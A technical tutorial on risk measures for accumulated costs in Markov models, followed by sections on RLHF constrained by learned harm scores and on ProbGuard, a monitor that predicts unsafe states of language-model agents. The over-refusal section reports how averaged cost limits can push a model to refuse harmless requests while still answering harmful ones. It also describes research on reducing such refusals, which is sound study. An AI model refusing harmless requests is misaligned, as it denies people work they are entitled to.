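The model has five phases: take-off, stable flight, manoeuvring, descent and landing. Each phase leads to the next with fixed probabilities, and each transition uses some energy. For example, going from stable flight into a manoeuvre uses more energy than landing after a descent. The reward measures this energy, but risk weights would add up in the same way. The model contains no choices, so it is a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed.

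The flights fall into two groups, a main group and a second group with much higher totals. The mean lies just above the main group and far below the second. A battery chosen for the average flight would run short on every flight in the second group.

### Computing the whole distribution

Ji and colleagues first compute the mean of the total, then the mean of its square, its cube and so on. These averages are called moments. If a state $s$ adds $r$ and the total still to come after it is $R'$, the new square is $(r+R')^2 = r^2 + 2rR' + R'^2$. Averaging over the next state gives

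$$m_2(s) = r^2 + 2r\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,m_1(s') + \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,m_2(s'),$$

where $m_1$ is the mean and $m_2$ the mean square. Each further moment takes one more system of linear equations, of the same size as the one for the mean. For the drone, the standard deviation is 4.91, about two thirds of the mean.

Sometimes the moments alone settle a question. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

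$$\Pr(X \ge \mu + a) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+a^2}.$$

With $a = 7.49$, the bound guarantees that at least 70% of flights use less than 15 units. The team used a version with three moments, which guarantees 68%. Either result is enough to confirm a requirement of 65%, but not one of 80%.

To answer the second question, the program fits a curve to the moments using a weighted mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the sum of several random waiting times with the same average. If several mixtures match equally well, it picks the most spread-out one, so that the curve has no features that the moments don't support. For the drone, three moments and three components were enough to show that the flight meets the 80% requirement.

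The team checked the curve against a million simulated flights. The computed probability of staying below a given total was never off by more than about 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a requirement of 80%, but it could miss the worst 5% of flights entirely. The only reported running times, 1.4 to 4.4 seconds on a laptop, are for a larger investment model with 2,899 states. Using more moments and components reduced that model's largest error from 17 to 7 percentage points, though not steadily.

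A slower method, described by Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng (2023) in *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, is safer for rare events. It tracks the probability of every combination of state and total reward so far, one step at a time, until the runs still under way have a negligible combined probability. It works for whole-number rewards and reaches any chosen precision. It took under a second on three of their five main test models, and about half an hour on a grid of 150 by 150 cells.

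### Two plans with the same mean

Suppose plan A always accumulates a risk of 10. Plan B accumulates 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. The mean can't tell them apart, and the alternatives disagree about how much worse B is:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a total above 100 | 0% | 1% |
| Smallest total that at least 95% of runs stay within | 10 | 0 |
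| Mean of the worst 5% of runs | 10 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 99.5 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.001$ | 10 | 17 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.01$ | 10 | 540 |

The third row even prefers plan B, because the catastrophe is rarer than 5% and this measure ignores everything beyond the 95% mark.

### A limit on the chance of exceeding a total

An engineer can require that a run's total risk exceed some figure with at most a given probability. This requirement depends on how much risk a run collects, unlike the limit on the probability of a mishap for planetary landings. For a fixed probability, the smallest figure that meets the requirement is the value at risk, as in the third row of the table.

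The policy then has to depend on the total so far, as *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) proves. For example, suppose the total for the cart from the first section must never exceed 10. When the cart meets a person on the second pass, it can go fast if it has collected nothing, since going fast adds exactly 10. If it has already collected 3 by driving slowly past someone, it must slow down again, even though the aisle looks the same.

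The measure also gives no reason for restraint once a run has passed the limit. If the limit is 100, a total of 1,001 counts the same as 101.

### The tail average

The tail average, also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), does reflect the size of the worst outcomes. For plan B, the worst 5% of runs are the 1% with a total of 1,000 and another 4% with a total of 0, so their average is 0.01 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 200.

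This number can also be read as a worst-case mean. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that a tail average equals the mean under the worst errors in the model's probabilities, within a set limit. For a 5% tail, each run can be up to 20 times as likely as the model assumes. If the catastrophe has a probability of 20% instead of 1%, plan B's mean is 200.

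To optimise a tail average, programs use the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_b\Big\{\,b + \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,X-b)\big]\Big\},$$

where $p$ is the share of worst runs. The computer picks an allowance $b$, stores it in the state and subtracts each risk weight from it. Only the excess over the allowance counts at the end, so the ordinary backward recursion can minimise its mean. The computer repeats this for many values of $b$ and keeps the best. According to *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), the best policy needs to know only the current state and the accumulated cost, however long the run has been.

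Elsayed-Aly and colleagues tried this with 101 allowances on a drone that surveys roads with the help of a human operator, using mission time as the reward. The number of states grew from about 17,000 to 1.7 million, and the computation took 2,366 seconds, compared with 4 seconds to find a policy that minimises the mean and compute its full distribution. The tail average fell only from 169.6 to 169.1, while the mean rose from 124 to 135. The trade-off was better in a betting game, where the tail average of the losses fell from 98.0 to 92.2 while the mean rose from 61.9 to 85.3.

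Chow and colleagues proposed a different method, which stores a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the total so far. Many later papers adopted it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can return the wrong policy no matter how finely the computer divides the levels. The method evaluates a fixed policy correctly. But when it searches for the best policy, it lets the policy adapt to whichever error in the probabilities is worst, although a real policy has to be chosen first. Methods that track the total don't have this flaw.

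### Penalties for deviation

Finance has long used scores that combine the mean with a penalty for variation. For risk, the score to minimise could be the mean plus 0.1 times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Plan B then scores 10 + 990 = 1,000. If its 99 harmless runs each collected 100 instead of 0, the mean would rise to 109, but the variance would fall to 8,019 because the totals would be closer together. The score would fall to 911, which counts as an improvement even though 99 runs became more dangerous. A policy that minimises this score would therefore add danger to safe runs to bring their totals closer to that of the bad run.

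Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, found the same problem when maximising a reward. Once a run has collected a large amount, the best policy under a variance penalty is to collect as little more as possible. They also show that penalising only deviations below the mean can fail to fix this, whatever the size of the penalty, if the deviations are squared.

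Penalising the average absolute distance from the mean solves the problem if the penalty factor is at most 1/2. The policy still has to keep track of the total up to a certain bound, and it may need random choices. Penalising only the part of the total beyond a fixed threshold is simpler. It never rewards making a safe run worse, and it needs no random choices. The formula for the tail average uses the same kind of penalty, but the minimisation sets the threshold.

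### Exponential utility

Exponential utility gives large totals disproportionate weight by averaging an exponential of the total and converting the result back:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big].$$

The number $\beta$ sets the aversion to risk. This measure, also known as entropic risk, doesn't require the policy to remember the total. Since $e^{\beta(x+y)} = e^{\beta x}e^{\beta y}$, the risk collected so far multiplies the score of every later option by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The recursion is almost the usual one:

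$$W_n(s) = \min_a\, e^{\beta r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{n-1}(s'), \qquad W_0(s)=1.$$

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, extend this to runs without a step limit, as long as every policy eventually ends the run. If the optimal value is finite, one fixed action per state is enough to achieve it.

The drawback is that $\beta$ has no obvious meaning and depends on the units. Multiplying all risk weights by ten has the same effect on the choice of plan as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. In the table, that tenfold increase takes plan B from slightly worse than A to 54 times worse. The exponential utility can also be infinite when the mean is modest. Suppose a machine adds 1 per step and continues with probability 0.9. Its mean total is 10, but its exponential utility is infinite for any $\beta$ above about 0.105.

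Su and colleagues therefore recommend entropic value-at-risk. As with the tail average, the user chooses a share of worst runs, and the method then searches for the matching $\beta$. They describe it as a close approximation to the tail average, but for plan B and the worst 5% it is about 768, almost four times the tail average of 200. It can therefore be far more cautious when harm is rare and severe.

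### What the alternatives cost to compute

The table summarises the worst-case cost for risk weights that are never negative:

| Objective | What the policy must know | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Current state | Polynomial time |
| Chance of exceeding a total | State and total so far | Exponential time |
| Tail average | State and total so far | Exponential time |
| Mean with variance penalty | State and total so far | Exponential memory |
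| Mean with absolute-deviation penalty (factor up to 1/2) | State and total so far; may need random choices | Quadratic program of exponential size |
| Mean with penalty beyond a threshold | State and total so far | Time grows with the size of the weights |
| Exponential utility | Current state | Recursion like that for the mean |

The exponential complexity comes from having to distinguish totals. A weight of a million has only seven digits, but the policy may have to behave differently at each of a million totals. Rounding the weights to a coarse scale therefore helps a lot in practice.

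No algorithm is likely to avoid all of the heavy computation. Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, report that deciding whether a policy can keep the chance of exceeding a total below a limit is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For the variance penalty, Baier and colleagues cite a stronger result that rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. With absolute deviations, even checking a fixed policy is hard.

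If weights can be negative as well as positive, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that always gives an answer. Such weights arise, for example, when a planner wants the tail average of output minus weighted risk in a run without a step limit. Piribauer and Baier show that such an algorithm would solve the Positivity problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear rule, such as $u_{n+2} = 3u_{n+1} - 4u_n$, ever becomes negative. It would also solve the Skolem problem, which asks whether such a sequence ever reaches zero. According to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026), mathematicians have worked on the Skolem problem for almost 90 years and still don't know whether an algorithm can solve it. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) mentions a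 recent result that one can, but the result depends on Cramér's unproven conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers.

Planners can avoid this difficulty by keeping risk and output in separate reward structures, or by setting a step limit.

### When the mean is good enough

The mean is quick to compute. It is also additive, so the expected risk of a week is the sum of the expected risks of its days, even if a bad Monday makes a bad Tuesday more likely. None of the other measures in the table is additive in general.

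It also suits operations that a company repeats many times. If a company runs plan B 10,000 times a year and the runs are independent, the expected total is 100,000, and the actual total will usually be between 80,000 and 120,000. Plan A gives exactly 100,000. For minor damage that the company pays for from one account, the two plans are nearly equivalent.

That argument fails if the bad outcome is a death or ends the operation, because later good runs can't compensate for it. It also fails for short series. In 20 runs of plan B, there is an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe, and otherwise the total is zero. The argument also requires the runs to be independent. If one software fault causes the catastrophe in every drone of a fleet on the same day, adding drones doesn't make the total more predictable.

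Even so, a tail average is harder to estimate than a mean. A hundred test runs of plan B have a 37% chance of including no catastrophe, in which case both estimates would be zero. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a tiny change in the assumed probabilities can shift a tail average by any amount. If a modeller adds a one-in-a-million chance of a total of a billion to plan B, the mean rises by about 1,000 and the mean of the worst 5% by about 20,000, while the value at risk stays at zero. Statisticians call the value at risk robust here, but a safety engineer may prefer a measure that changes, and Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage.

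A discount can replace a constant chance of stopping only if the objective is the mean. For a machine that adds 1 per step, a discount of 0.9 always gives a total of 10. With a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the mean is also 10, but the worst 5% of runs average about 38. Su and colleagues therefore warn against this substitution for risk-averse objectives.

### Changing one's mind during the mission

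Suppose a drone turns back immediately on half of its missions, at no risk. On the other half, it flies on and can take one of two routes. The long route always adds a risk of 40. The short one adds 60 in one flight out of 20 and nothing otherwise. The mean of the worst 5% depends on when the operator calculates it:

| When the operator calculates | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | 40 | 30 |
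| After the drone has flown on | 40 | 60 |

Before take-off, the short route looks better, because only 2.5% of all missions end badly. Once the drone has flown on, 5% of the remaining possibilities are bad, so the long route looks better, even though the operator has learned nothing surprising.

In *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, Chow and Pavone (2015) call a risk measure time-consistent if, whenever two plans are identical up to some moment and one is no riskier at that moment whatever has happened so far, that plan is also no riskier at the start. The tail average of the total fails this test. An operator who recalculates on the way will switch to the long route, which is worse by the measure used to justify the mission.

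One remedy is to stick to the original plan, which the policy can do if it stores the total so far and the original allowance $b$. The operator must then accept an action that looks too risky at the time, much as a mission-wide limit on failure allowed a large risk in a dust storm.

The other remedy is to apply the tail average, at every step, to the sum of the current charge and the value of the next state. In the example, this gives 40 for the long route and 60 for the short one, both before and after take-off. Chow and Pavone cite a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

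But nesting compounds the caution at each step. If each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of adding 1, the nested value is 10, as if all ten would go wrong. The chance of that is about one in ten trillion, and the true mean of the worst 5% of runs is about 2.3. Su and colleagues object that nested values are hard to interpret and depend unpredictably on the order of rewards.

Few measures avoid the choice between these remedies. Shapiro and Li report that only the mean and the maximum split exactly into steps of the same kind, among measures that meet three conditions: the measure depends only on the distribution of the total, it doubles when every total doubles, and a mixture of two losses is never riskier than the average of their risks. Exponential utility also splits, although it doesn't meet the doubling condition. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), it is the only convex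 measure based on the distribution alone that stays consistent over time. The mean and the maximum are its limits as $\beta$ approaches zero and infinity, so all three belong to one family.

How much consistency should count is less clear. Whether a policy is consistent depends on how the operator measures the remaining risk later, and the operator need not reuse the same tail average. Shapiro and Li show that almost any policy remains optimal under some choice of later measures, provided no other policy beats it in every outcome. Consistency is therefore weak evidence for a policy unless someone can justify those later measures independently. The drone's operator would need a reason to judge the short route by its worst 10% after take-off, the share that makes the two calculations agree.

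## Language models trained against a learned cost score

A chatbot can do harm through what it writes, for example by explaining how to commit a crime. The engineers gave each action in the welding cell a risk weight, but a chatbot has too many possible answers for anyone to do the same. Developers can instead train a separate model to score answers for harm, then train the chatbot to keep the average harm score of its answers under a limit.

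Training a language model against a learned cost score builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on people's judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that get a high reward. If people give only one overall preference, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves.

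In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference. Several later experiments use the dataset described in *BeaverTails* (2023), which also labels the two separately.

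### What a cost of zero means

The cost model gives each answer a score $C$. For a pair in which people ranked answer $w$ as more harmful than answer $l$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_w C_w)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_l C_l),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The comparison term pushes the score of the more harmful answer above the other. It depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. The two label terms set the zero point by pushing harmful answers above zero and safe ones below.

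If the labels alone determined the score, $\sigma(C)$ would be the probability that people label the answer harmful. A score of 0 would mean a 50% probability, −3 about 5%, and +8 almost 100%. The score therefore reflects how clearly harmful an answer is more than how much damage it could do, and an answer at +8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one at +4. Averaging these scores raises the same problem as adding up severity classes.

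The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all rounds of the project matched people's safety labels for 86% of test answers and their harm rankings for 70% of pairs.

### One charge per answer

Writing an answer fits the MDP model, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the addition of a token, which is a word or part of one, as each action. But Dai and colleagues apply the cost model's score only at the last token. An answer with three dangerous passages therefore doesn't necessarily get three times the score of an answer with one, whereas it would if each passage had its own risk weight. The limit applies to the average score over prompts and the answers the model might give.

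*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version closer to accumulated risk, in which every token can incur a cost and the total is a discounted sum.

Dai and colleagues ideally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, they limited the average instead:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le B,$$

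where $R$ is the reward for helpfulness. The limit $B$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They enforced it with the Lagrangian method, which also trained the simulated robots. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many other methods limit the average for the same reason.

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, according to human annotators. After three rounds of training, this share had fallen to 2.45%. The model's Elo ratings, based on human judgments, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Part of the improvement may come from new prompts that researchers wrote between rounds to provoke harmful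 answers.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed exchange rates between reward and cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme rates improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other, and the moderate rates of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable rate.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Earlier sections used risk weights of zero or more, so a safe run could add nothing to the total but couldn't reduce it. Here a safe answer has a negative cost, which can cancel the positive cost of a harmful one. Suppose a model gives nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8. The average is

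$$\frac{9\times(-1)+8}{10}=-0.1,$$

which meets a limit of 0. If the harmful answer got worse and its cost rose to +10, the average would be +0.1, above the limit. The model could get back under it by lowering the cost of each safe answer to −1.2, without changing the harmful one.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their remedy is to replace each negative cost with zero before averaging:

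$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big].$$

In the example, the nine safe answers now each have a cost of 0, and the average is 8/10 = 0.8. Making safe answers safer no longer lowers the average, so the model meets a limit of 0 only if none of its answers has a positive cost.

During training, the program uses the sign of each answer's cost to sort a batch into safe and harmful answers. It trains the model on safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on harmful ones for a mix of helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on lower cost can only rise, as it did for robots with a budget of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it. Once the weight reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty and can't guarantee that training eliminates every harmful answer.

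They compared their method with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | Positive costs only | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
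| Llama 3.2-3B | Positive costs only | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

("None" means before safety training.) The fifth row shows the offsetting, with an average cost far below zero even though the same cost model rates 23% of the answers as harmful. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the limit on average although nearly half its answers were harmful. Training with the average limit made it no safer, whereas counting only positive costs reduced the number of harmful answers.

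The reward model also rated answers as slightly more helpful after training with the new method than before safety training, and as less helpful after Safe RLHF. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring negative costs. For Alpaca-7B, the team used a Safe RLHF model published by Dai and colleagues, and for Llama they trained the new method with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as for Safe RLHF. The percentages in the fourth column also come from the cost model used in training, although GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training, ranks the methods in the same order.

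### Stricter averages and tail limits

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, that an average cost estimated from a sample can be too low by chance. Their method adds a safety margin during training, then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and releases it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. In single training runs at five limits from 0 to −12, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

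Safe answers can still offset harmful ones under this test. With ten answers, the example above fails at 90% confidence because the sample is small. With 4,000 answers in the same proportions, the upper bound is about −0.05 and the model passes, although 400 answers are harmful. The team also trained the cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that set the zero point, so a limit of 0 on their scale doesn't mark the border between safe and harmful answers.

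Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply a fixed penalty when the average cost exceeds the limit. Their method resembles that of Peng and colleagues, but it averages the costs before replacing negative values with zero, rather than after. In the example, averaging first gives a penalty of 0, while replacing negative costs first gives 0.8. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because, they argue, a limit on every answer would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst violation.

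A tail limit lies between these two approaches. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks the old model's answers and the new model's answers separately by cost, then compares the two models at each rank. It requires a minimum total improvement across the ranks, and can give extra weight to the most harmful ones. If only the worst share of answers gets any weight, this corresponds to the tail average.

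The paper's constraint adds up the improvements but ignores ranks that get worse. Suppose every answer from the old model has a cost score of 0, and the new model gives nine answers at −12 and one at +100. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the requirement of 10 used in the experiments. If only the worst tenth counts, the improvement is zero and the model fails. The paper states that its guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, and reports that this condition is typically almost met by the end of training.

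On a model with 3 billion parameters, the tail average produced 97% safe answers and Safe RLHF 93%, again according to the cost model used in training. The tail average had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but its worst answers had lower costs. Its answers also had a lower win rate under the reward model. Weights that rise gradually towards the worst answers produced 96% safe answers, with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

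The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the model trained on the tail average as less harmful than the Safe RLHF model on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that applies the tail average to the reward, so the language model learns to improve its least rewarded answers without a separate cost limit.

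### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal is often a language model's safest answer, much as an emergency stop is the safest response in a welding cell. Refusing harmless requests, called over-refusal, makes the model less useful, just as needless stops reduce the cell's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that several well-known models of 2023 refused innocent questions because of single words. A common test was to ask how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. The book says that such refusals have since become less prominent, and warns against blaming them on the training method.

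A limit on the average cost can still encourage over-refusal. In an invented example, a model receives one harmless and one harmful request equally often. Refusing either request has a cost of −10 and a reward of 0. Answering the harmless one has a cost of −2 and a reward of 3, and answering the harmful one has a cost of +10 and a reward of 8. The harmful answer can have a high reward because people judge helpfulness without regard to harm.

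| Behaviour | Average cost | Average of positive costs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the harmless request | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer only the harmful request | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Answer both | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Refuse both | −10 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0 on the average cost, the best policy answers the harmful request and refuses the harmless one, because that refusal lowers the average cost enough to allow the harmful answer. Choosing randomly between answering and refusing doesn't increase the total reward. For example, if the model always answers the harmless request, it can answer the harmful one only 60% of the time, for a total reward of 7.8. If only positive costs count, the best policy answers only the harmless request.

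Counting only positive costs removes one reason for over-refusal, but it makes errors in the cost model more serious. If the cost model wrongly assigns a positive cost to a useful answer, safe answers cannot offset it, and the language model learns to avoid that answer. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model from Safe RLHF reacts strongly to certain words. For example, it rated as unsafe a reply that advised calling a locksmith instead of picking a lock.

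They also blame the pairwise comparisons. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe answer above zero just because it is less safe than the others. But in Dai and colleagues' formula, every comparison includes both answers' labels, so each label counts four times. When the highest-scoring safe answer is at zero, each comparison with a safer answer pushes it up by less than 1/2, and its label in that comparison pushes it down by exactly 1/2. A cost model that fitted this formula perfectly would therefore keep safe answers below zero, so sensitivity to words seems a better explanation for the errors.

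Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on labels alone. They counted an answer as unsafe if it could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intention. This rule is simple to apply, but it can penalise useful answers to legitimate questions about topics such as computer security.

Better labels may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct safety labels can still reject harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse a harmless request if its meaning was close to cues they had learned to associate with refusal. Training on harmless requests that resemble these cues substantially reduced over-refusal while preserving strong defences against attempts to bypass the safety training.

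Developers can use XSTest and OR-Bench to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that these benchmarks contain harmless prompts with risky-sounding language. Peng and colleagues used safety tests that focus on harmful or controversial requests, so their higher safety rates don't show whether the model also refuses harmless requests more often.

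### Limits for each prompt

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) limit over-refusal directly. They train a model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one while keeping the probability of a standard refusal above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. These limits replace the learned cost score during training. Each training example has its own penalty weight, which rises if the model violates that example's limit, so easy prompts can't compensate for difficult ones.

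| Training | Distance from the helpful model | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit, looser | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average limit, stricter | 5 | 78% |
| Limit for each prompt | 0.2 | 96% |
| Limit for each prompt, relaxed | 0.12 | 77% |

A smaller distance means the model's answers to ordinary instructions have changed less. The relaxed version lets individual prompts exceed their limits, subject to a penalty, which keeps the model closer to the helpful one but makes it less safe.

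With a limit for each prompt, the model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its success rate in comparisons on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Average limits and earlier methods reduced that success rate by 9% to reach the same refusal rate. The worst 5% of violations averaged 0.09 with a limit for each prompt and 0.31 with an average limit. In a separate search-ranking task, tightening the average limit did not reduce the largest violations.

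The 5% loss covers everything that makes an answer less useful, not only refusals. The ordinary instructions rarely sound dangerous, so the loss could be larger on harmless prompts that do, like those in XSTest.

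## Language-model agents: predicting unsafe states from recorded runs

Besides writing answers, a language-model agent uses tools to do things like read files, send emails or control a robot, so it can do damage directly. Steps that are harmless by themselves can also add up to an accident. For example, a household agent may put water on the stove and then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel, and the unattended stove can start a fire.

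*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts such accidents from recordings of earlier runs. The monitor estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of adding up risk weights.

### From recordings to a warning

Experts first define the unsafe state. For the stove, the state is unsafe when the stove is on, the agent is outside the kitchen, and the agent has been away for longer than a set time. These three yes-or-no conditions give at most eight abstract states, and the software removes combinations that can't occur. The model includes nothing else about the house.

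The software then translates each recorded run into a sequence of abstract states and counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off has a 31/184 chance, or about 17%, of turning the stove on next. Since the recordings may lack rare transitions, the software adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible:

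$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n(s,s')+1}{n(s)+k(s)}.$$

Here $n(s,s')$ is the number of recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$, $n(s)$ is the total number of recorded transitions out of $s$, and $k(s)$ is the number of possible next states. If a state has 30 recorded transitions and three possible next states, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, instead of 0.

The result is a Markov chain, not an MDP, because it describes what the agent tends to do next without listing its other options. The failure probability $u(s)$ satisfies

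$$u(s) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,u(s'),$$

with $u=1$ in the unsafe state and $u=0$ wherever the run can no longer become unsafe. PRISM solves these equations. During a run, the monitor intervenes if the chance of staying safe, $1-u(s)$, is below a threshold $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.9$, it intervenes when the failure probability exceeds 10%.

The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning identifies the rule the agent may break, the current state and the transition that triggered the alarm. After a warning, the agent still chooses its next action.

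Rules with a deadline need a countdown in the state. For example, under one traffic rule, a car must stop within 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds, when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. The countdown drops by one each cycle, and the run becomes unsafe if it reaches zero before the car stops.

### Tests in a simulated home and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each household task to learn each model. Their agent was based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, so current agents may behave quite differently.

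| Intervention | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting almost eliminates unsafe runs, but at least 87% of its runs are safe but don't complete the task. Warning the agent leads to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. It also leads to half as many unsafe runs as stopping it at 0.3, with almost the same number of completed tasks.

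The threshold doesn't limit the share of unsafe runs. With $\theta=0.9$, the monitor intervenes when the failure probability exceeds 10%, yet 14% of the runs with warnings were unsafe. This may be because the agent can ignore a warning.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues included it to show that the monitor works however a system chooses its actions. They measured how long before a violation the monitor gave its first warning in seven scenarios, and how often it raised an alarm in safe runs:

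| Threshold $\theta$ | Average warning time, by scenario | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe run, so its alarms don't distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At a setting of 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. In one of them it came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

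The delay matters less for the household agent. Solving the equations takes about 430 milliseconds per decision, but the program can solve them in advance for every state. This cuts the delay to less than 50 milliseconds per decision in models with up to 32 states, which is short compared with the time the language model needs.

### What 30 recorded runs can establish

Wang and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee, of a kind called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). If $p$ is the true failure probability and $\hat p$ the model's estimate, then

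$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

They chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If someone repeatedly recorded new sets of runs and learned a model from each, at least 95% of the models would be within 10 percentage points of the truth.

This takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models. The figure of 185 matches Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimating a single probability:

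$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 184.4.$$

With 30 runs, the same formula allows an error of about 25 percentage points, so the true failure probability could be 35% when the estimate is 10%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for the guarantee, but they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful anyway. Rare failures require far more data, since limiting the error to one percentage point takes about 18,400 runs by this formula.

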